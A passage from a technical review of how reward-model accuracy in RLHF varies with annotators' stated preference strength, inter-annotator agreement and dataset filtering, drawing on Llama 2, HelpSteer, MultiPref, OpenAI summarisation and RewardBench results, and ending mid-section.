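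| Small: 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on the middle two ratings, but lowered it by 0.2 points on the closest pairs. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Compared with the small margins, the large ones were slightly more accurate at the top three ratings but 0.7 points less accurate on the closest pairs, so their average was lower. With equal numbers of pairs at each rating, both averages would have been 65.8%. Which margins are better therefore depends on the share of test pairs at each rating.

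None of these differences is large enough to be conclusive. Even with 14,000 test pairs, an average of 63% has a standard error of 0.4 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, but retraining the same model with the data in a different order could shift its accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The gain on the clearest pairs is the most convincing because it is the largest and appeared with both sets of margins.

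The margins also pushed responses towards very high or very low scores, splitting the scores into two groups, and the split was stronger with the large margins. Pairwise accuracy would not have revealed this change. Touvron and colleagues saw the split as a reason to work on calibration, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how the scores are distributed.

Later tests of the margin gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their own rated pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 comparison pairs. Models trained from scratch averaged 91.5% with and without the margin, but the margin raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness scores, the margin raised the average from 92.7% to 93.0%. Multiplying the loss by the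 rating gave higher averages than the margin in both cases, at 92.7% from scratch and 93.7% from the helpfulness model.

One weakness of the margin is that its values must be chosen by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* calls such choices ad hoc, since no theory of how people assign ratings implies that "significantly better" should mean a margin of 3. Its alternative treats each rating as a range of score gaps and learns the boundaries between the ranges during training. If the model gives a "slightly better" pair a very large gap, this loss reduces the gap. The margin loss never does, because a larger gap always lowers that loss.

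The paper compared the two methods in six combinations of three language models and two rated datasets. On RewardBench, learned boundaries gave a higher average than margins in five combinations and the same average in the sixth. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, they did better in four and worse in two. The advantage was clearer when the models predicted the rating itself. On 448 test pairs, the model trained with learned boundaries came within one level of the annotators' rating 72.5% of the time. A model trained with margins did so 48.7% of the time, even after the researchers had fitted boundaries to its score gaps. A reward model can thus pick the better response about as often as another model but be much worse at predicting how much better that response is.

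### How the mix changed as the chat model improved

Over successive batches of Meta's data, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" grew sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the chat model. Each new batch used responses from the latest versions, so annotators more often had to choose between two good answers.

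Other changes may have contributed. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones, deliberately collected longer conversations, and kept adding new annotators. Harder prompts might produce two responses with different faults, which are difficult to compare. New annotators might also use the scale more cautiously than experienced ones. Whatever the cause, a reward model tested on each new batch would be tested on a growing share of close pairs.

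A change in the mix of ratings can change the helpfulness model's average accuracy even if the model stays the same. In an invented example, an early batch has 30% "significantly better" pairs, 30% "better", 25% "slightly better" and 15% "negligibly better / unsure", and a late batch has 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order. With the published accuracy at each rating, the model would average 67.9% on the early batch and 61.7% on the late one, a fall of 6.2 points.

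As the chat model improves, the reward model can therefore seem to get worse. It can also actually get worse, if new versions of the chat model write in ways that its training data didn't cover. Accuracies at each rating help to tell the two apart. If accuracy holds steady at each rating and only the average falls, the cause is a change in the mix of ratings. If accuracy also falls on "significantly better" pairs, the reward model probably needs new training data, unless annotators have started to use that rating for less obvious differences.

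Testing old and new reward models on the same pairs keeps changes in the mix of ratings from affecting the comparison. Touvron and colleagues report that accuracy rose with more training data and larger models, and was still rising when they had used all their data. The change in mix doesn't affect the comparison between sizes if they tested every size on the same pairs. The comparison over time also requires that the test pairs stayed the same as new batches arrived.

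The change in mix also affects the averages for the final reward models. Half of the test pairs came from the first seven batches, when clear pairs were more common, but 80% of all comparisons came from the last seven. The test sets therefore probably contain a larger share of clear pairs than the full data. The helpfulness model would probably have averaged less than 63.2% on pairs drawn at random from all 1.4 million comparisons, and even less on pairs from the last batch.

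## What other rated datasets report, and which pairs they leave out

No other developer seems to have published a breakdown like Llama 2's. The public datasets HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref include ratings of preference strength, and researchers have trained reward models on them, but no one appears to have published a table of accuracy at each rating for any of the three. The closest results measure strength in another way or cover only pairs with a clear preference.

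Wang and colleagues tested their *HelpSteer2-Preference* models on RewardBench, whose pairs have no strength ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* comes closer to reporting accuracy by preference strength. It describes models trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with the best version of each selected by its pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracies and ratings were therefore available for the same pairs, but the paper's analysis of the ratings measures how well a model predicts them. Khorasani and colleagues checked HelpSteer3's ratings against other annotators, not against a reward model.

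### The closest equivalents to Llama 2's breakdown

The best recent parallel is a study of language models that judge which of two texts is better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma-4 model on 15,000 pairs of short arguments. Crowd workers had already rated each argument separately, which gave it a quality score from 0 to 1. The argument with the higher score counted as the winner, and the difference between the two scores counted as the strength of the preference.

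Accuracy was 55.0% for the small judge and 57.1% for the large one when the scores differed by 0.25 or less. It rose to 93.3% and 95.0% when they differed by more than 0.75. Llama 2's safety model has a similar range, although the figures at either end depend on where the researchers set the boundaries.

These accuracies leave out many pairs. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and a pair counted only if the judge chose the same argument both times. This rule excluded 33.5% of pairs for the small judge and 10.7% for the large one. On the remaining pairs, their overall accuracies were 78.5% and 80.4%. A judge that changes its choice with the order is right once and wrong once, so such a pair can be counted as half right. If the few declared ties are also counted as half right, accuracy over all pairs is 69% for the small judge and 77% for the large one.

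Leaving out unresolved pairs can also hide a change in one model. After further training, the small judge left 47.3% of pairs unresolved. On the 6,433 pairs it resolved both before and after this training, its accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. Before the training, it scored 78.5% on all the pairs it could resolve, so limiting the comparison to fewer pairs was enough to raise its score by about four points.

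*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* tested its models only on pairs where participants rated one answer "much better" than the other. The 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. After quality checks, 821 judgements remained: 148 ties, 382 "slightly better" and 291 "much better".

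The dataset leaves out slight preferences because people repeated them less reliably. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later and chose the same answer for 17 of 29 slight preferences (59%) and 34 of 46 strong ones (74%). With so few repeats, the difference could be due to chance.

Even on these clear pairs, a public reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 did poorly. Its accuracy was 58.8% when given only the question and the answers, and 52.9% when also given the stored facts. Always choosing the answer written without those facts would have scored 55.0%. When given the facts, Skywork rated the personalised answer higher 81.1% of the time, while participants preferred it 45.0% of the time. Strong preferences are therefore not always easy to predict, because people differ in, for example, whether they welcome a reference to their job.

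A model that the researchers fitted to other participants' choices predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy. They describe this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences. That rate is not the label noise ceiling, which the earlier formula for agreement puts at about 85% if the repeated choices are independent. The 72.8% is also a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, where slight preferences occur too. If the model scored 60% on those, its accuracy over all 673 preferences would be 65.5%.

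| Source | What chose between the responses | Measure of strength | Pairs counted | Closest pairs | Clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues | Llama 2 safety model, on safety | Annotator's rating | At most 14,000 | 55.3% | 94.3% |
| Touvron and colleagues | Llama 2 helpfulness model, on helpfulness | Annotator's rating | At most 14,000 | 54.7% | 80.7% |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Small Gemma-4 judge | Difference in crowd scores | About 10,000 | 55.0% | 93.3% |
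| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Large Gemma-4 judge | Difference in crowd scores | About 13,400 | 57.1% | 95.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Skywork, without stored facts | Annotator's rating | 291 | Not tested | 58.8% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Model fitted to participants' choices | Annotator's rating | 291 | Not tested | 72.8% |

### How HelpSteer2-Preference removes disputed pairs

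A breakdown of HelpSteer2-Preference by preference strength would lack many of the closest pairs, because Wang and colleagues removed them before any training or testing. Three to five annotators rated most pairs, and the final rating is the rounded average of the three most similar ratings. The researchers dropped 10% of pairs because even these three ratings were more than two points apart. For example, the three most similar of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. Of the remaining pairs, they dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, including 352 for validation.

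Together, the two rules remove every pair on which the retained annotators disagreed about the winner. Since nobody could answer zero, the only ratings within two points of each other that favour different responses are −1 and 1. Three ratings that mix −1 and 1 average a third of a point in one direction, which rounds to zero. If all three annotators favour the same response, the average is at least one point from zero and the pair stays. A "slightly better" label in the final data therefore usually means that three people preferred the same response, whereas the same label in Llama 2's data records one person's choice.

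The filtering also raised the measured agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues used a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after they removed outlying ratings and widely disputed pairs, and 0.878 after they also removed the zero pairs. Much of this rise is automatic, because keeping the three most similar of five ratings would make even random answers look more consistent. The 0.878 measures how clean the labels are after filtering, so 0.489 is the better measure of how often people agree when they first see a pair.

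Removing the zero pairs would raise a reward model's headline accuracy from about 64.7% to 67.5% if the model were as accurate at each preference level as Llama 2's helpfulness model. Before they were removed, zero pairs made up 22% of the data and "slightly better" pairs 33%. The published standard deviation of the ratings, 1.72, implies that about 28% were "better" and 17% "much better". For the zero pairs, the estimate uses the Llama 2 model's 54.7% accuracy on "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. It is rough because the two scales do not match exactly, and it leaves out the effect of dropping the widely disputed pairs.

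Filtering makes sense for training, and Wang and colleagues removed the zero pairs because an average near zero signals low confidence and might add noise. For testing, filtering makes the labels more reliable but leaves an easier set of pairs than the annotators saw.

The validation set is also too small for a precise breakdown. If its mix of ratings matches the rest of the data, it has about 150 "slightly better" pairs, 127 "better" and 75 "much better". An accuracy of 60% on the "slightly better" pairs would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. HelpSteer3, with more than 40,000 pairs, would allow a much more precise test.

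### Does "slightly better" mean the same thing in every dataset?

The HelpSteer3 ratings suggest that annotators on different projects may not use the same rating in the same way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven options as before, but the ratings were distributed differently in different parts of the dataset. All the averages in the table are close to zero, so a larger standard deviation means that ratings lay further from zero.

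| Data | Pairs | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Most common ratings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | 18,638 | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science and engineering | 4,918 | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better", either way | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero | 1.70 |
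| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near zero | 1.72 |

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the milder multilingual ratings. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger ratings than Translated's annotators did. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' responses differed less. ShareGPT consists of users' conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023, when models were weaker, especially outside English, and people may have asked for simpler things.

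Neither explanation is enough alone. Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference, where ratings cluster around zero. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their ratings cluster around "better". Both causes may have played a part, and coding questions may be harder than other questions from the same source. The responses could also explain some of the difference between the two datasets, since HelpSteer3 paired different models from a pool of 17, with 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. But they can't explain the difference within HelpSteer3 if every part drew on the pool in the same way.

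How to compare accuracies depends on the explanation. If easier prompts produced more similar responses, "slightly better" can mean the same thing throughout, and reweighting to a common mix of ratings makes the comparison fair. If Translated's annotators were more cautious, Scale AI's annotators would have rated some of their "slightly better" pairs "better". A reward model would then look more accurate on slight preferences in the multilingual data, even if it judged all languages equally well, and reweighting would not correct this. Having both companies rate the same pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

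Another remedy is to give each rating a fixed meaning. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback (2024)* proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If annotators could follow this instruction, a perfect model tested against one person's choice per pair would score 75% on slight preferences in any dataset. Llama 2's helpfulness model scored 60.9% on its "slightly better" pairs. If those labels had met the definition, and the model's errors had been independent of the annotators' errors, the model would have matched the majority on about 72% of the pairs. But annotators would have to guess how other people would vote, and they may be no better at that than at rating their own preference.

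### Does stated strength help in training?

If the ratings were mostly noise, a reward model should gain nothing from learning them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on MultiPref with ResponseRank, their method of training on pairs ranked by strength. With stated ratings, it takes one clear and one slight preference from the same annotator, so that differences in how people use the scale matter less. Writing c for the score gap on the clear pair and s for the gap on the slight one, the loss is

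loss = −log( e^c / (e^c + e^s + 1) ) − log( e^s / (e^s + 1) ).

The loss is 0.72 when the gap is 2 on the clear pair and 1 on the slight one. Swapping the gaps raises it to 1.53, although the model still ranks both pairs correctly. The method uses only the order of the two ratings, so nobody has to choose a margin for "clear" pairs.

The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times with different test sets. Their results include a control in which the order of strength was random.

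| Training method | Accuracy on MultiPref | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, three passes over the data | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary loss, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| ResponseRank, random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |

On MultiPref, the stated-strength order scored 3.0 points higher than three passes of ordinary training, but two passes of ordinary training scored slightly higher still. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding overfitting, and even the random order produced part of it. RewardBench 2 is more informative because its pairs come from elsewhere. There, the random order scored 4.9 points lower than three passes of ordinary training, while the stated-strength order scored 0.6 points higher, a small and uncertain gain. The 5.5-point difference between the two orders suggests that the ratings carry some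 information. However, slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so 33% of comparisons had no partner and received the ordinary loss. This may have reduced the harm from noisy rankings in the stated-strength version.

The accuracies reported for MultiPref also omit many close pairs. Ties made up 26% of the individual annotations, and Kaufmann and colleagues excluded tied preferences from both training and testing. The 74% accuracy covers only pairs where the combined vote had a winner.

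*Beyond Binary Preferences* kept the HelpSteer2 pairs that annotators rated zero, meaning equal. Its best method came within one level of the annotators' rating on 72.5% of pairs, and a model trained with margins did so on 48.7%. Rating every pair zero would come within one level on about 55% of the dataset, the combined share of zero and "slightly better" pairs, so the model trained with margins did worse than a constant answer. The best method matched the exact rating 29.7% of the time, compared with about 22% for always answering zero. It had learned something about preference strength but was far from reproducing the ratings.

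### Accuracy by the model's own score gap

Some published plots show accuracy rising with "preference strength" when the horizontal axis is the reward model's score gap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) includes one, to check whether accuracy rises with the gap as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the averaged score gaps described earlier and found more frequent agreement with GPT-4's labels at larger gaps. Such plots test whether a model is more accurate when it is more confident, but they don't show whether it does worse on pairs that people find close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* separates the two questions, because participants had rated every test pair "much better". Its model was right on 88.8% of the quarter where it was most confident, and the published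 figures imply about 62% on the less confident half. Accuracy therefore varied by about 27 points among pairs with the same human rating. Sorting by score gap also puts the pairs in a different order for each reward model, so two models with identical curves may make their mistakes on quite different pairs.

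## Do people agree less on pairs they rate as close?

Llama 2's reward models scored about 55% on the closest pairs, either because the models were poor at ranking those pairs or because the labels were nearly random. Agreement between annotators can help tell which. If two people almost always choose the same response, the problem is the model, but if they agree only half the time, no model could do much better than chance. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed more often on distinct responses than on similar ones, but they give no figures. OpenAI's summarisation study gives figures, but it graded difficulty by the source of the summaries, not by how people rated them.

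### Agreement on easy and hard summaries

Stiennon and colleagues sometimes did the labellers' task themselves and counted how often they and the labellers preferred the same summary. They ignored how confident each person was and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Agreement was about 65% when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. It was about 85% when the most proficient labellers compared a summary by the post's author with one from a model that had only learned to imitate such summaries. The gap therefore reflects both the labellers' skill and the difficulty of the comparison. Agreement among the researchers themselves, which doesn't depend on the labellers' skill, is a better guide to the effect of difficulty. It ranged from about 65% on the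 hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest.

When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many of their disagreements may have come from details one person missed, though people also defer to each other in discussion.

The study doesn't report agreement rates for each level of the labellers' stated confidence. Low-confidence labels did carry some information, because leaving them out made the reward model worse, though they improved it less than high-confidence labels did. To choose between reward models, the researchers used only the labels above each person's confidence threshold, so they selected their models on the clearer pairs.

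### Comparing the reward model with a second labeller

Stiennon and colleagues also compared how often people agreed with each other to how often they agreed with two reward models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model at the same randomness setting, so neither had the advantage of coming from a better model.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers | A labeller and a vote of several others | A labeller and the larger reward model | A labeller and the smaller reward model |
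|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 65.8% |
| Large model, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 67.5% |
| Large model, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 57.4% |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller did on all three kinds of pair. People and reward models all agreed less on summaries from the model trained by reinforcement learning. The fall in agreement between labellers is uncertain because their 60.4% agreement rate on these summaries has a standard error of 5.9 points.

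Matching people as well as another person does is not the same as reaching the label noise ceiling, since the second person also makes unusual choices. If p is the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair, the earlier formula for agreement between two independent annotators, p² + (1 − p)², never gives more than p, because

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p) ≥ 0.

The ceiling, which is the average of p, is therefore at least as high as the agreement rate. The two are equal if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The gap is largest if every pair has the same size of majority.

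With 60.4% agreement, the highest possible accuracy on the hardest summaries is between 60% and 73%, before allowing for sampling error. The larger reward model's 62.3% could be nearly the best possible score or about ten points below it, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone.

Another of OpenAI's tests does isolate a failure of the reward model, a bias towards length. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared each edited version with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the new version 88.6% of the time and the larger reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred the new version 76.2% of the time, but the reward model did so only 66.0% of the time. Noisy labels cannot explain this ten-point difference, because people and the model judged the same pairs. An overall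 accuracy figure would not have revealed the bias.

### Training on pairs with high and low agreement

OpenAI sent a few of its comparisons to many labellers. Two summaries of a post about a US road trip received 11 votes each, while in another pair all 22 votes went to the same summary. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses these repeated judgements to examine which comparisons are most useful for training.

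They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The paper reports accuracy only as training curves, which show the highest accuracy for the balanced set and clearly the lowest for the low-agreement set.

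Gooding and Mansoor do give numbers for a second test, in which the reward models scored news summaries that experts had already rated. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
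| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A model trained only on disputed pairs learned little, as expected if many of its labels could easily have been reversed. The evidence for the balanced set is weaker. It did best on coherence and relevance but much worse than the high-agreement set on consistency, and both averaged a correlation of 0.57. The random sample averaged 0.63, although Gooding and Mansoor note that it resembled the balanced set because few pairs had repeated labels to choose from.

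They argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a model trained on such pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality. When they used the reward models to train a summariser, the balanced set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. They judged those summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries. ROUGE is a poor substitute for human judgement, and in OpenAI's study it matched labellers' choices only about 57% of the time.

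Gooding and Mansoor did not split the test pairs by agreement, so their study does not measure how accurate reward models are on disputed pairs. They did find that labels on such pairs make poor training data.

### The held-out-annotator test on HelpSteer3

The most direct test of whether stated strength predicts agreement is by Khorasani and colleagues (September 2026). They asked whether strong ratings from some HelpSteer3 annotators predict another annotator's choice better than weak ratings do.

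For each pair with at least three ratings, they set aside each annotator's rating in turn. They kept the case only if all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, and averaged the strength of those annotators' ratings, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". They then checked whether the annotator they had set aside preferred that response too.

| Average strength of the other ratings | Held-out votes | Agreement | 95% interval |
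|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 95.65% to 96.95% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 99.79% to 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 99.81% to 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with an interval from 2.98 to 4.32 points. A larger sample of 57,566 votes gave a difference of 4.20 points.

These rates are far higher than the 60 to 80% that OpenAI found, mostly because of how NVIDIA prepared the data. As in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept a pair only if its three most similar ratings were within two points of each other. If two annotators rate a response "better" and a third rates it "slightly worse", their ratings are three points apart and the pair is excluded. The only disagreement this limit allows over which response is better is one "slightly better" vote against two "slightly better" votes for the other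 response. Agreement in the upper two groups therefore had to be 100%.

The totals fit this explanation exactly. A unanimous pair with three ratings adds three votes to the test. A pair split two to one adds only the dissenting vote, because setting aside either member of the majority leaves two people who disagree. If every pair had three ratings, the 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs must have come from 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. Those 118 dissents among the 3,236 votes in the weakest group give an agreement rate of 96.35%.

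The filter also fixed the order of the three groups, because it allowed disagreement only in the weakest group. The result is consistent with people agreeing less on close pairs, but the same filter would have produced a similar table if strength had made no difference to the original ratings. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their figures apply only where the remaining annotators agreed, and that 100% does not mean universal agreement.

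The 96.35% figure is also not a good estimate of how reliable slight preferences are, because it leaves out the pairs that NVIDIA discarded and gives each split pair a third of the weight of a unanimous one. Weighted kappa also depends heavily on how the ratings are prepared. It is 0.890 for the filtered ratings of HelpSteer3, while Zhang and colleagues, who kept the disputed ratings, report 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. They released the individual ratings for both datasets, so other researchers could repeat the held-out test without the filter.

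### When annotators strongly prefer opposite responses

Those unfiltered ratings include the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, so a strong preference does not guarantee an easy pair. MultiPref's four annotators stated how strong their preference was, while for HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one helpfulness score from the other and called a difference of two or more points significant.

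A wider group of pairs, in which annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference, made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Each pair had three to five annotators, and one such clash among them was enough to count it. The percentages therefore don't show how likely a second annotator is to reject a given strong rating, and nobody seems to have published that likelihood for each level of strength.

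Each label in Llama 2 was one person's choice, and some of the pairs may have been disputed in this way even when they were rated "significantly better". The helpfulness model got 19% of the "significantly better" pairs wrong, but for some of these, most people might have preferred the response the model scored higher.

Reward models' predictions do not seem to reflect such disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label, then recorded the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

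| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody preferred the other response | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Significant preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

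On MultiPref, both models were slightly more confident about the most disputed pairs than about the pairs on which annotators agreed, though the test set contained only 74 of the most disputed pairs. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident about the most disputed pairs. Training on every label made the models less confident overall but hardly improved their ability to tell disputed pairs from those on which annotators agreed.

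Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by testing whether small score gaps could identify strongly disputed pairs. They measured the probability that a random disputed pair had a smaller score gap than a random other pair, which would be 0.5 by chance. The models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, both below chance, so a small score gap does not indicate that people disagree strongly.

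Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model trained to predict both the average reward of each response and how much people's opinions of it would vary. Detection of disagreements rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while pairwise accuracy stayed the same, at 66.4% and 68.4%. The disagreements are therefore partly predictable from the text, which they would not be if they were random careless clicks.

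### Are the disagreements taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects taste. They read 100 disputed pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to list ten causes, and three of them then classified 50 more from each dataset. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of pairs, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% and 24%.

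If they are right, more careful annotators would not remove most of the noise. A larger panel could establish which response most people prefer, but a model that always chose that response would still lose accuracy when scored against individual labels.

The classification probably understates annotator error, however. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a cause of disagreement will usually find one, even when an annotator misread the prompt. The three classifiers agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.58). The classification also excluded pairs on which every preference was slight, so it provides little evidence about disagreement on the closest pairs.

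OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement through discussion, which suggests that error also causes some disagreement, since such high agreement would be surprising if they had differed mainly in taste. However, the researchers had written the criteria together, and summaries have a narrower purpose than chatbot answers.

The other result comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated only 59% of their slight preferences when they judged the same pairs again with their first choices hidden. Differences in taste between people cannot explain why one person's answer changes. But participants could also answer "about the same", and the study counted a switch to that answer as a failure to repeat the choice. Some of the other 41% may therefore have been changes to a tie rather than reversals.

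### Do older test sets cap accuracy at 60 to 70%?

If people disagree this much, older test sets may leave reward models little room to improve. Citing earlier work, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) state in *RewardBench* that annotator disagreement limits accuracy to 60 to 70% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and OpenAI's summaries. This limit was one of their reasons for building a new benchmark.

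Lambert and colleagues' own results cast some doubt on the claimed 70% cap. Eight of the 18 leading open models they list had an average accuracy between 71.4% and 75.3% across four older test sets. This does not refute the claim, because they name only two of the four sets as capped. The other two are a selection from Stanford Human Preferences and an Anthropic set of 221 comparisons. A model that scored 70% on both capped sets could still average 75.3% by scoring about 81% on the other two.

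Llama 2's helpfulness model only just exceeded the supposed limit on Anthropic's two sets of comparisons, but it scored 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries, well above the limit. A vote of several OpenAI labellers also exceeded it, predicting another labeller's choice 74.4% of the time on one set of pairs.

The ceiling on reward model accuracy is usually higher than the rate at which two annotators agree. If they agree on 60% of pairs, the ceiling is between 60% and 72%, and if they agree on 70%, it is between 70% and 82%. The ceiling equals the agreement rate only in the extreme case where people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

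OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. If the test pairs are similar and the labellers chose independently, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on the summaries is between 72% and 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. A model that scores 65% can still improve by at least seven points, while one that scores 75.5% may have anywhere from almost nothing to eight points left to gain.

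## Benchmarks that set the difficulty of pairs by design

When annotators disagree, a reward model may score low on close pairs because the labels are unreliable. Some researchers therefore build pairs in which one response is objectively better, for example by adding an error to the other response or by checking both with a program. If accuracy still falls on the harder pairs, noisy labels can't be the main cause. But the definition of "hard" varies by benchmark and is seldom based on how close people found the two responses.

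### Strong responses against weak ones

The first benchmark for reward models was RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Its pairs fall into four sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and expect a good reward model to get every one right.

Most Chat pairs contain one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. In 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and the far weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected one. Another 28 Chat pairs contain a response rated 10 and one rated 1. The Chat Hard pairs come mainly from LLMBar, which includes pairs designed to fool language models acting as judges. In many of these, the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different prompt.

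Of the 20 leading open models in 2024, 18 scored above 91% on Chat, and the best reached 99.4%. On Chat Hard, 16 of the 20 scored between 55% and 69%, and the best reached 76.8%.

This resembles the fall from clear to close pairs in Llama 2's results, but closeness was not what made Chat Hard difficult. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model, got 91.9% right on a small group of 37 close pairs, in which the chosen response was rated 7 or 8 and the rejected one 5 or 6. It got only 31.3% right on the 134 pairs whose rejected response answered a similar but different prompt, which means it usually preferred the rejected response.

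The ranking of the models also changes between the two sections. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chat model whose word probabilities can serve as reward scores. It scored below Starling-RM-34B on Chat, 57.3% to 96.9%, but above it on Chat Hard, 70.2% to 57.2%.

### How RewardBench fixes the mix

RewardBench tests every model on the same mix of pairs. The overall score gives four sections equal weight and a fifth, made up of older test sets, half weight. The Chat section therefore counts as much as Reasoning, which has four times as many pairs.

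The weights can still change which model ranks higher. RM-Mistral-7B beat StableLM 2 12B Chat by 79.3% to 77.4% in the published ranking. Without the older test sets, StableLM 2 12B Chat would have won by 81.0% to 79.8%.

By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gave this as one reason for dropping the benchmark when they tested their HelpSteer3 models. They also objected to clues in the maths pairs, where the chosen response put its final answer in a box and the rejected one put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the right response from its layout. Some of the Chat Hard labels also came from GPT-4, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. A score of 95% may therefore overstate how well a model recognises better answers.

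### When extra options lower the score

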